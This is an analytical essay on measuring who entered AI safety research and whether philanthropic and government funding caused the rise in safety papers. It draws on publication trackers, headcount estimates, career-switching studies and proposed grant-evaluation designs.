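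The dataset also probably lacks at least half of the papers that a frontier definition would pick out, which can make repeat authors look like one-time authors. Suppose that everyone had written exactly two safety papers and the filters had an independent 50% chance of finding each paper. A quarter of the authors would appear with two papers, half would appear with one, and a quarter would be missing. Two-thirds of the authors in the dataset would then wrongly appear to have written only one safety paper.

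Authors with only one paper are common in every subject. About 30% of the 5.3 million people who wrote a computer-science paper between 1990 and 2025 had only one, according to figures in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026). That is far below 78%, but it covers 36 years and a whole discipline. A fairer comparison would be with another small, fast-growing topic at the same conferences in the same years.

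Having two papers doesn't prove much either, since both might come from one project and appear at the same conference. Roytburg and Miller kept only papers on safety and ethics, so their data don't show what else an author has written. A professor with 200 papers on other subjects and a student with none look identical if each has written one safety paper. The 22% figure is therefore rather weak evidence about persistence and no evidence about whether the authors were established.

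### Other clues about who writes safety papers

The Tracker checked safety papers for links to its own list of safety organisations and funders, which gives some idea of how much existing safety groups contributed. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 whose full text it could retrieve had one. The number of papers without a link therefore rose from four to 804.

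People at the known safety organisations can't have produced most of the growth by publishing more, unless the search missed most of the papers' links to those organisations. The search did miss some links, since it covered only each paper's first page and the start of the acknowledgments. The 804 papers could still come from professors who switched to safety, students, researchers who relabelled their work, or people who have worked on safety for years in ordinary university departments.

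*What holds AI safety together?*, a study by doctoral students in social science, maps co-authorship across 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The students found that a small number of people with several affiliations hold the network together, and that these people often move between universities and companies mid-career. These moves don't show researchers entering the field, because a safety researcher who leaves a university for an AI company was already in it.

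Researchers' moves from universities to companies affect the counts, because a company may publish less of someone's work than a university would, or publish it only on its own website. If several productive safety researchers joined companies in the same year, the number of conference papers might fall while the amount of research rose.

### Moves into AI and into language-model research

Lu and colleagues applied a version of the author-history method to all of computer science. They took 7.2 million papers from OpenAlex and followed the 3.7 million authors who had written at least two of them. For each year an author published, they labelled that person as working on AI, computer systems or theory, depending on which field most of the person's papers were in. They counted a move whenever the label changed from one year of publishing to the next.

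Lu and colleagues found 918,862 moves, of which 53.8% ended in AI. They describe this as over half of topic-shifting researchers moving into AI. About 494,000 moves were into AI and up to 424,000 could have been out of it, so the net gain could be as small as 70,000. They report that AI gained more people than it lost in every year they studied, but the size of the gain is unclear.

Their method also counts moves by people who never changed direction, because it doesn't require a new label to last. Someone who divides their time evenly between AI and systems and publishes one paper a year will, on average, change labels in half of all years, which is between four and five moves over ten years. Each change back to AI adds one to the total of moves into AI.

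Using this method for safety would create the opposite problem. Many people who write about safety write mostly about other subjects, so labeling authors by their main subject would miss them. Safety would never count as Banda's main subject, although he wrote 17 safety papers.

Lu and colleagues also found that researchers at about the 82nd percentile of earlier output were the most likely to move into AI, more so than beginners or the most prolific. Researchers were less likely to move the longer they had spent in their current field, and more likely to move after a gap in publishing. If the same were true of safety, funders could reasonably hope to attract people with solid records.

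The result for age is harder to accept. The probability of moving peaked at 31.8, and Lu and colleagues conclude that movers are mostly in mid-career. But they define age as years since a person's first publication, so someone at the peak would be in their late fifties. If 31.8 were the person's actual age, they would be at the start of their career. Merged records may have contributed to this result, because combining two people's records tends to produce both an earlier first publication and a false change of subject.

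To check their name matching, Lu and colleagues looked up 100 authors by hand and found that 96 had no one else's papers listed under their names. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. They checked whether different people's papers had been combined in one record, but not whether one person's papers had been split across several, so the check can't be used to estimate how many established researchers the database wrongly showed as newcomers.

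Language-model research is a closer comparison for safety. In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) studied 16,979 preprints and found that half of all first authors in 2023 were new to the subject and came from areas of computer science other than language processing. This shows that researchers can take up a new subject very quickly when it becomes important, but not that established researchers did so, because first authors are often students, and a student with one earlier paper on computer vision also comes from another area. The 2023 figure also can't show how many of the newcomers stayed.

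This influx makes it harder to tell whether safety itself attracted established researchers. Someone who moved from computer vision to language models in 2023 and then wrote about jailbreaks changed subject mainly because of language models. An author-history study would correctly count this person as having entered safety, but the appeal of safety may have had little to do with the move. Researchers could check this by comparing safety with other language-model topics, such as translation or computer code. If established researchers entered all of them at the same rate, there would be no sign that safety had special appeal.

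### Studies of entry in other sciences

Economists have used this kind of comparison to study entry into scientific fields. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happens to a field when its leading figure dies. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while active, and defined each scientist's field as the papers most closely related to the scientist's own. They compared these fields with similar ones whose leaders were still alive.

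After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field, relative to comparison fields. Papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by about 8%, and many of these people were new to the field. If the economists had counted only total papers, they would have missed most of this, because one group's output fell while the other's rose.

The same could happen in safety. If existing safety researchers moved to companies and published less while outsiders published more, the total paper count would understate how many people had entered the field. The comparison fields matter just as much, because all of science was growing, so a rise in outside authors would mean little without a baseline.

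Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far researchers move when they change subject by comparing the journals a paper cites with those its author cited in recent years. The less the two sets have in common, the further the author has moved. Across millions of papers and patents, work that was further from its author's earlier research tended to have less impact. This held in nearly every field, and the penalty had grown over five decades.

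Their measure could help detect relabelling. If Ruiz had only renamed her old subject, her new papers would cite much the same literature as her old ones, and the distance would be close to zero. In machine learning, papers on every topic appear at the same few conferences, so the comparison would have to use the individual papers an author cites instead of the journals.

Hill and colleagues' result also gives established researchers a reason not to switch. A widely cited professor who moves into safety can expect to lose some recognition, at least at first, but less if their old field is close to safety. One would therefore expect more people to come from neighbouring subjects such as robustness or language processing than from distant ones. Migration is also hardest to distinguish from relabelling in these neighbouring subjects.

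They also found that papers further from an author's earlier work were less likely to be published. Counts of accepted papers may therefore miss people who tried to enter safety research but whose first papers were rejected.

### What headcounts add

Another approach is to count people instead of papers. One person estimated in September 2025 that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. Two people who each spend half their working time on safety count as one full-time equivalent. The same person's estimate for 2022 was about 400, including 300 in technical work.

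| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff (full-time equivalents) | about 300 | about 600 | about 2-fold |
| Safety papers in the Tracker | 48 | 744 | 15.5-fold |

If the same people had written all these papers, they would have had to publish nearly eight times as much in 2025 as in 2022. Some increase is plausible, since young organisations need time to produce their first papers and some researchers began to submit work that they would once have posted online. But an eightfold increase is implausible, so most of the growth in papers probably came from people whom the headcount leaves out.

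The headcount covers staff at 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, which its compiler found using an AI search tool and then looked up online. An academic objected that a great deal of safety research happens in places that don't call themselves safety organisations, including ordinary university departments and Chinese research institutes. The compiler agreed, giving the example of a self-described language-model researcher who spends part of their time on new alignment methods. Researchers like this might have moved into safety from another subject, so the headcount is least complete for the people most relevant to this question.

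It also overcounts in places. It includes one research centre at 25 full-time equivalents, although someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its research was relevant. One organisation appears twice in the technical list, at 10 and at 40. Such errors could change the total by a few dozen people but hardly affect the comparison with papers.

The number of people who have contributed to safety research can be in the thousands while the number who do it for a living is in the hundreds. Roytburg and Miller counted 13,426 authors on papers that touched on safety. If those authors spent an average of 5% of their time on the subject, they would amount to about 670 full-time equivalents. The headcount and the author count also use different definitions, and many of those authors wrote about robustness or explainability.

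Researchers' descriptions of themselves have changed even faster than the headcount. The compiler found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar in 2022, and over 300 in 2025. Researchers can easily add an interest to their profiles, so some of the new names will belong to people who had worked on technology policy for years and adopted a more fashionable term for it.

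None of these headcounts includes what people did before, so a doctoral graduate in her first job and a professor who gave up a career in robotics each count as one. Adding each person's doctoral subject and previous job to the list would give a rough measure of how many people moved into safety work from other fields, including those at companies and governments who rarely publish.

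## Whether funders can be credited with the growth

Knowing who moved into safety research would not show why they moved. Funders linked to effective altruism hope that their grants are part of the reason. The most direct evidence comes from the AI Safety Research Tracker, whose makers linked about a quarter of its safety papers to a known safety organisation or funder. But crediting funders with the growth would require knowing how many papers would have been written without their money.

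### How the Tracker traced papers to funders

The Tracker's makers listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders, then searched for their names on each safety paper's first page, where authors give their affiliations, and in its acknowledgments. A name can also appear for other reasons, for instance because the paper tests one of OpenAI's models, so a language model classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgment or only a mention.

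The makers could retrieve the full text of roughly 2,300 safety papers, and about 600 of these had a confirmed link. Authors credited Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund (a smaller effective-altruist fund) in 10, and the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology) in 8. Together, these three funders appear in at most 6% of the 2,300 papers.

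Many of the other links are to companies. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. A paper by DeepMind staff counts as linked even if no charity helped fund it, so the 600 linked papers are a poor measure of philanthropic funding.

The language model also identified the organisation that had probably led each paper. It attributed 48 papers to MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with mentors; 46 to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal; and 42 to Google DeepMind. This ranking depends heavily on the rules. A company counted as leading only if its own authors led the paper, but a fellowship could count even if it appeared only in the acknowledgments. The makers say their lenient rule for non-companies gave Mila some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored.

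They estimate that the search missed about 10% of affiliations, for example because a paper credited a mentor deep in an appendix. It also missed any organisation that was not on their list. *A genealogy of AI safety* records 24 new organisations in 2024, many with five people or fewer, so the list may be less complete for recent papers.

### Most of the growth has no visible link

Comparing the first and last years shows how much of the increase came from linked papers:

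| | 2019 | 2026 | Increase | Part of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked papers | 5 | 150 | 145 | 15% |
| Papers without a link | 4 | 804 | 800 | 85% |
| All papers with full text | 9 | 954 | 945 | 100% |

If the search found only 90% of the linked papers in 2026, the true number was about 167, and papers without a link still account for 83% of the increase. Linked papers would account for half of the increase only if the search had missed more than two-thirds of them.

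The 85% depends more on the choice of final year than on the search. Because 2019 had only nine papers, the figure is close to the share of 2026 papers with no link, which is 84%. Across all years, about 74% of the papers have no link.

The Tracker's makers describe the linked share as slightly shrinking, although it fell from 56% in 2019 to 16% in 2026. The 2019 figure is nearly useless as a baseline because it rests on five papers out of nine, which gives a 95% interval of 21% to 86%. The combined share for 2020 to 2025 is a better baseline. Subtracting the two end years from the 600 linked papers leaves about 445 for that period, or about 34% of the 1,320 safety papers the Tracker counted.

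| Years | Linked papers | Safety papers | Linked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| 2020–2025 | about 445 | 1,320 | about 34% |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 150 | 954 | 16% |

The total of "about 600" is rounded, but the middle share would still be 30% if the real total were 550. The linked share therefore roughly halved between 2020–2025 and 2026. Some of the fall may be artificial if the list lacks newer organisations or if safety groups favour NeurIPS. The makers' public data would show whether the share fell steadily or dropped suddenly in 2026.

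### Paying for a paper and causing it

A funder causes a paper if the paper would not exist without the funder. An acknowledgment alone cannot show this. In the invented example below, a funder's name appears in 150 of 1,000 safety papers.

| | Little influence | Much influence |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that name the funder | 150 | 150 |
| Papers that name it and would not exist without it | 20 | 120 |
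| Papers that do not name it and would not exist without it | 10 | 250 |
| All papers the funder caused | 30 | 370 |

The Tracker's search would give the same result in both cases, although the funder's influence is twelve times larger in the second.

*How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* reports interviews with successful grant applicants in other fields, some of whom said they had finished much of the research before applying because reviewers wanted so much preliminary evidence. One said that applicants "practically have to have half the grant done" first. A safety paper that thanks a funder may therefore report a project that its authors had already chosen and begun without the grant.

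Researchers also adapt their proposals to suit funders. In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, 18 comments from researchers described tailoring ideas, topics or methods to what was likely to win funding. One medical researcher wrote that people sometimes use a large grant as income and spend a small part of it on the basic research that interests them. Funding acknowledgements can therefore mislead, because a professor might thank a safety funder for work that is about safety mainly in its wording, or do safety research with money from a grant for something else.

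Funders can also influence papers that never name them. Suppose a funder pays for a summer fellowship in 2021. A student who attends it starts a doctorate the next year and persuades her supervisor to work on oversight. By 2025 the supervisor's group has published five safety papers, all funded by a government grant. None of the papers would have a link in the Tracker, though the fellowship may have led to all five. Research agendas and workshops can have similar effects.

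*A genealogy of AI safety* lists about $764 million in individual grants, of which $326 million (43%) went to field-building, including fellowships and funds that make further grants. That total includes large government programmes, so it overstates what philanthropists spent on field-building.

The Tracker's makers conclude from the falling linked share that funders should improve the quality and relevance of research by people already interested in safety, rather than only increase the number of papers and researchers. That may be good advice, but the linked share is weak support for it. If earlier fellowships and workshops brought in many of the authors without a link, the number of newcomers could fall once funders stopped paying for those programs.

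### What else changed around 2024

The Tracker's count of safety papers rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024. Several other things changed at about that time. Preprints give a better idea of whether the growth came before or after those changes, because researchers can post them without waiting for review. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts preprints by keyword, so its figures are rougher than the Tracker's.

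| Year | Safety preprints | Preprints on preference training | Safety papers in the Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | 25 | 31 |
| 2022 | 427 | 43 | 48 |
| 2023 | 890 | 275 | 101 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 1,010 | 370 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 1,777 | 744 |

Safety preprints rose by 22% in 2022, then by 108% in 2023 and 146% in 2024. The acceleration began in the first full year after ChatGPT's release, as one would expect if ChatGPT were the main cause. Grants usually pay out over several years to people who start at different times, so they would be more likely to produce a gradual rise.

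The timing does not rule out an effect of funding, however. Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on technical safety peaked at $81.7 million in 2021 and was about $28 million in 2024. If a grant takes three years to produce conference papers, because a professor has to recruit students and they have to learn the subject, the peak in spending would line up with the jump in papers. But there is only one peak and one jump, so we cannot tell whether the match is a coincidence.

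The spread of preference training as a standard technique is another possible cause. Preprints on it rose by 735 between 2023 and 2024, while safety preprints rose by 1,301. If every preprint on preference training also counted as a safety preprint, preference training would account for 56% of the rise. It probably accounts for less in the Tracker, where the whole category of alignment training makes up only a fifth of safety papers across all years. It therefore explains at most part of the jump at the main conferences.

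Company hiring had little direct effect on the counts. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together appear on at most about 10% of the Tracker's safety papers. The indirect effect could be much larger, since a doctoral student who wants a job at one of these companies has a good reason to write about problems that matter to it. Asking new safety authors why they chose their subject would provide some evidence, although people do not always know or admit how much a salary influenced them.

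Public money probably came too late to explain much of the 2024 increase. Governments became major funders in 2023, when Britain set up its AI safety taskforce with £100 million. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems added $20 million, and ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, put $74 million into a safety programme. Researchers need time to win a grant, hire people and finish a project, so this money is more likely to have affected the papers of 2025 and 2026.

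The papers' subjects also fit poorly with the idea that grants directed the growth. *A genealogy of AI safety* found only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, the Tracker's largest subdomain. Open Philanthropy gave $25.4 million from 2021 to 2023 to Redwood Research, the organisation most associated with AI control, but the Tracker has only nine papers on control. However, general grants and fellowships also paid for interpretability research, and control researchers may publish mostly outside the main conferences.

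These causes are also connected. Preference training grew out of safety research, including a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others on learning from human preferences. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in the same year. If that research helped make ChatGPT possible, Open Philanthropy may have had a small part in what looks like the main rival explanation for the growth. Nobody can say how much later a similar product would have appeared otherwise.

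I think ChatGPT and the wider growth of language-model research best explain the timing of the jump, but funding may have affected its size. When language models suddenly became important, researchers who wanted to study their safety could start from existing agendas and learn from people already trained in the subject. One could test this by comparing university departments that had a funded safety group before 2022 with similar departments that did not. If safety papers by researchers outside these groups grew faster after 2022 in the departments that had one, that would suggest that earlier funding made the response larger.

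### Comparing funded and unfunded researchers

The most useful comparison group is the applicants a funder nearly supported. Suppose a funder scores applications out of 100 and funds those that score at least 70. Applicants who scored 71 are probably much like those who scored 69, so later differences between the two groups are mostly due to the grant. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

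Suppose 50 applicants scored just above a funder's cutoff and 50 just below it. Three years later, 30 of the funded group and 20 of the others are still publishing on safety. The estimated effect is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 39 points. A funder that makes a few dozen academic grants a year would have to combine several years of data to get a useful estimate.

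The result would also depend on what happened to applicants who narrowly missed getting a grant. Economists who studied applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1980 to 2000 found that a standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They suggest that rejected applicants found money elsewhere. Safety researchers had fewer alternatives when Open Philanthropy dominated the field's funding, so its early grants may have made more difference than its recent ones.

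*Early-career setback and future career impact (2019)* compared junior scientists who narrowly won NIH funding with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups later published about the same number of papers, but those who had missed had more citations per paper and a higher proportion of highly cited papers. One possible reason is that some of the weaker scientists gave up after being turned down, leaving a stronger group. A study of safety grants should therefore follow every applicant, including those who leave research. Otherwise it could miss the grants' main effect, which may be to keep people in the field.

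A funder may also influence people before it makes any decision. *Money, Time, and Grant Design (2023)* distinguishes a grant's effect on its recipients from its effect on who applies. If a new safety programme leads 200 professors to read the literature and write proposals, and some of those it rejects pursue their ideas anyway, the programme has influenced both funded and rejected applicants. Comparing the two groups at the cut-off would measure only the difference between them and so understate the programme's effect.

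Another design is to compare the same researchers before and after a grant. If the safety share of their papers rose from 10% to 40%, this comparison alone would attribute 30 percentage points to the grant. But if the share among similar researchers without a grant rose from 10% to 30% over the same years, the grant's effect would be closer to 10 points. Without that second group, a study of grants made in 2022 would attribute much of ChatGPT's effect to the grants.

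The safety share of the two groups' papers has to have been changing in the same way before the grant. People often apply because they have already decided to move into safety, so their share would have risen anyway. Comparing the two groups over several earlier years would reveal some of these cases, but would miss anyone who decided shortly before applying and had not yet published on safety.

Chance differences in funding can help with this. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, used one to study NIH competitions that set aside $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse. The NIH reviews applications in groups by scientific subject but funds them from the budgets of separate institutes, such as the one for cancer. Two equally good proposals can have different chances of success when one institute has more to spend. Myers found that winners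 published more than losers and wrote papers closer to the competition's topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was a similar accident in AI safety. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, paid out $18.7 million in identifiable AI safety grants in 2022 before the exchange failed that November. Some grantees then had to return money. The exchange failed for reasons unrelated to the quality of anyone's research, so one could compare researchers who lost their grants with researchers funded by others. But few people were affected, and other funders may have replaced some of the lost money.

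Random choice would be better still. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that science agencies set up units of 5 to 10 researchers to run randomised experiments on the agencies' funding methods. More simply, a safety funder that cannot afford all the applications of similar quality could draw lots among them. It would lose little if its reviewers could not reliably rank those applications anyway.

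### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Myers also estimated how much money scientists want in return for changing subject. He examined how their decisions to enter NIH competitions depended on the money available and on how similar the topic was to their earlier work. If scientists apply to work on less familiar topics only when much more money is available, they must be reluctant to change subject.

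Myers estimated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change the subject of their research by 30%. That is much more than any common type of NIH grant provides. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of the study, in which a change of one standard deviation required four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers (2020) again concludes in *The Elasticity of Science* that even a small change requires a substantial sum.

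A change of one standard deviation is smaller than it may sound. In one of Myers's examples, a scientist has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and next testing a vaccine against a relative of HIV in monkeys. A move from computer vision to AI alignment could well be larger.

At $4 million per scientist, the $28 million that Open Philanthropy spent on technical safety in 2024 would redirect seven people, and the $81.7 million from 2021 would redirect about 20. If this price applied to machine learning, grants alone could not have persuaded hundreds of established researchers to move into safety.

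Funders can probably pay less to get machine-learning researchers to switch topics. Biomedical scientists often use equipment that costs over $100,000 per item and may be useless for another subject, whereas someone who studies language models can use the same computers to study their safety. The NIH also uses its targeted competitions partly to fill gaps, so the topics tend to be ones that scientists had avoided. Safety was such a topic in 2016, but by 2024 it was popular and researchers could publish on it at the best conferences, so a smaller grant may have been enough to persuade them to switch.

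Students have less to give up than professors do, since they have not yet built a reputation in another subject. I therefore expect a given amount of money to bring in more new researchers than established ones. That would be a success for a funder who wanted more safety research, but less so for one who hoped to win over the leaders of the field.

The terms of a grant may also matter. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, longer grants made researchers plan to take more risks, but only if they had tenure (a permanent university post). Changing subject is risky, so a long grant might do more to persuade a tenured professor than a junior one. But realistic differences in grant design had small effects. Replacing a standard NIH grant with one 15% smaller and 30% longer would change the probability of choosing a given research strategy by only about one percentage point.

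Myers also found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants seemed to be more productive, perhaps by enough to offset the extra cost. If the same is true of safety grants, funded researchers will publish more than others partly because they were already more productive, and simply comparing the two groups' output would overstate the effect of the funding.

### Evaluations by the funders themselves

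Funders could make many of these comparisons with records they already have, but none appears to have published one for its academic grants or fellowships in AI safety. Outsiders can learn from public lists and acknowledgments who received a grant, but usually not who was rejected or how close the decision was.

A funder could instead ask its grantees what they would have done without the money. This takes little effort, and the answers can be informative when a grantee had a specific alternative, such as a job offer in another field. But grantees who hope for more money have a reason to say the first grant made a large difference. Past fellows who stayed in the field also tend to answer surveys at a higher rate than those who left. Suppose 60 of 100 fellows still work on safety, and 54 of them reply to a survey, compared with 16 of the 40 who left. Then 77% of the replies would come from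 fellows who stayed, although only 60% of all the fellows did.

A funder could check publications instead of relying on replies. It could match all its applicants since 2018 to the Tracker's public labels and publish, without naming anyone, how many wrote safety papers before and after its decision, with separate counts for those it funded, nearly funded and clearly rejected. Results for the funded and nearly funded groups would be better evidence about the funder's influence than any count of acknowledgments.
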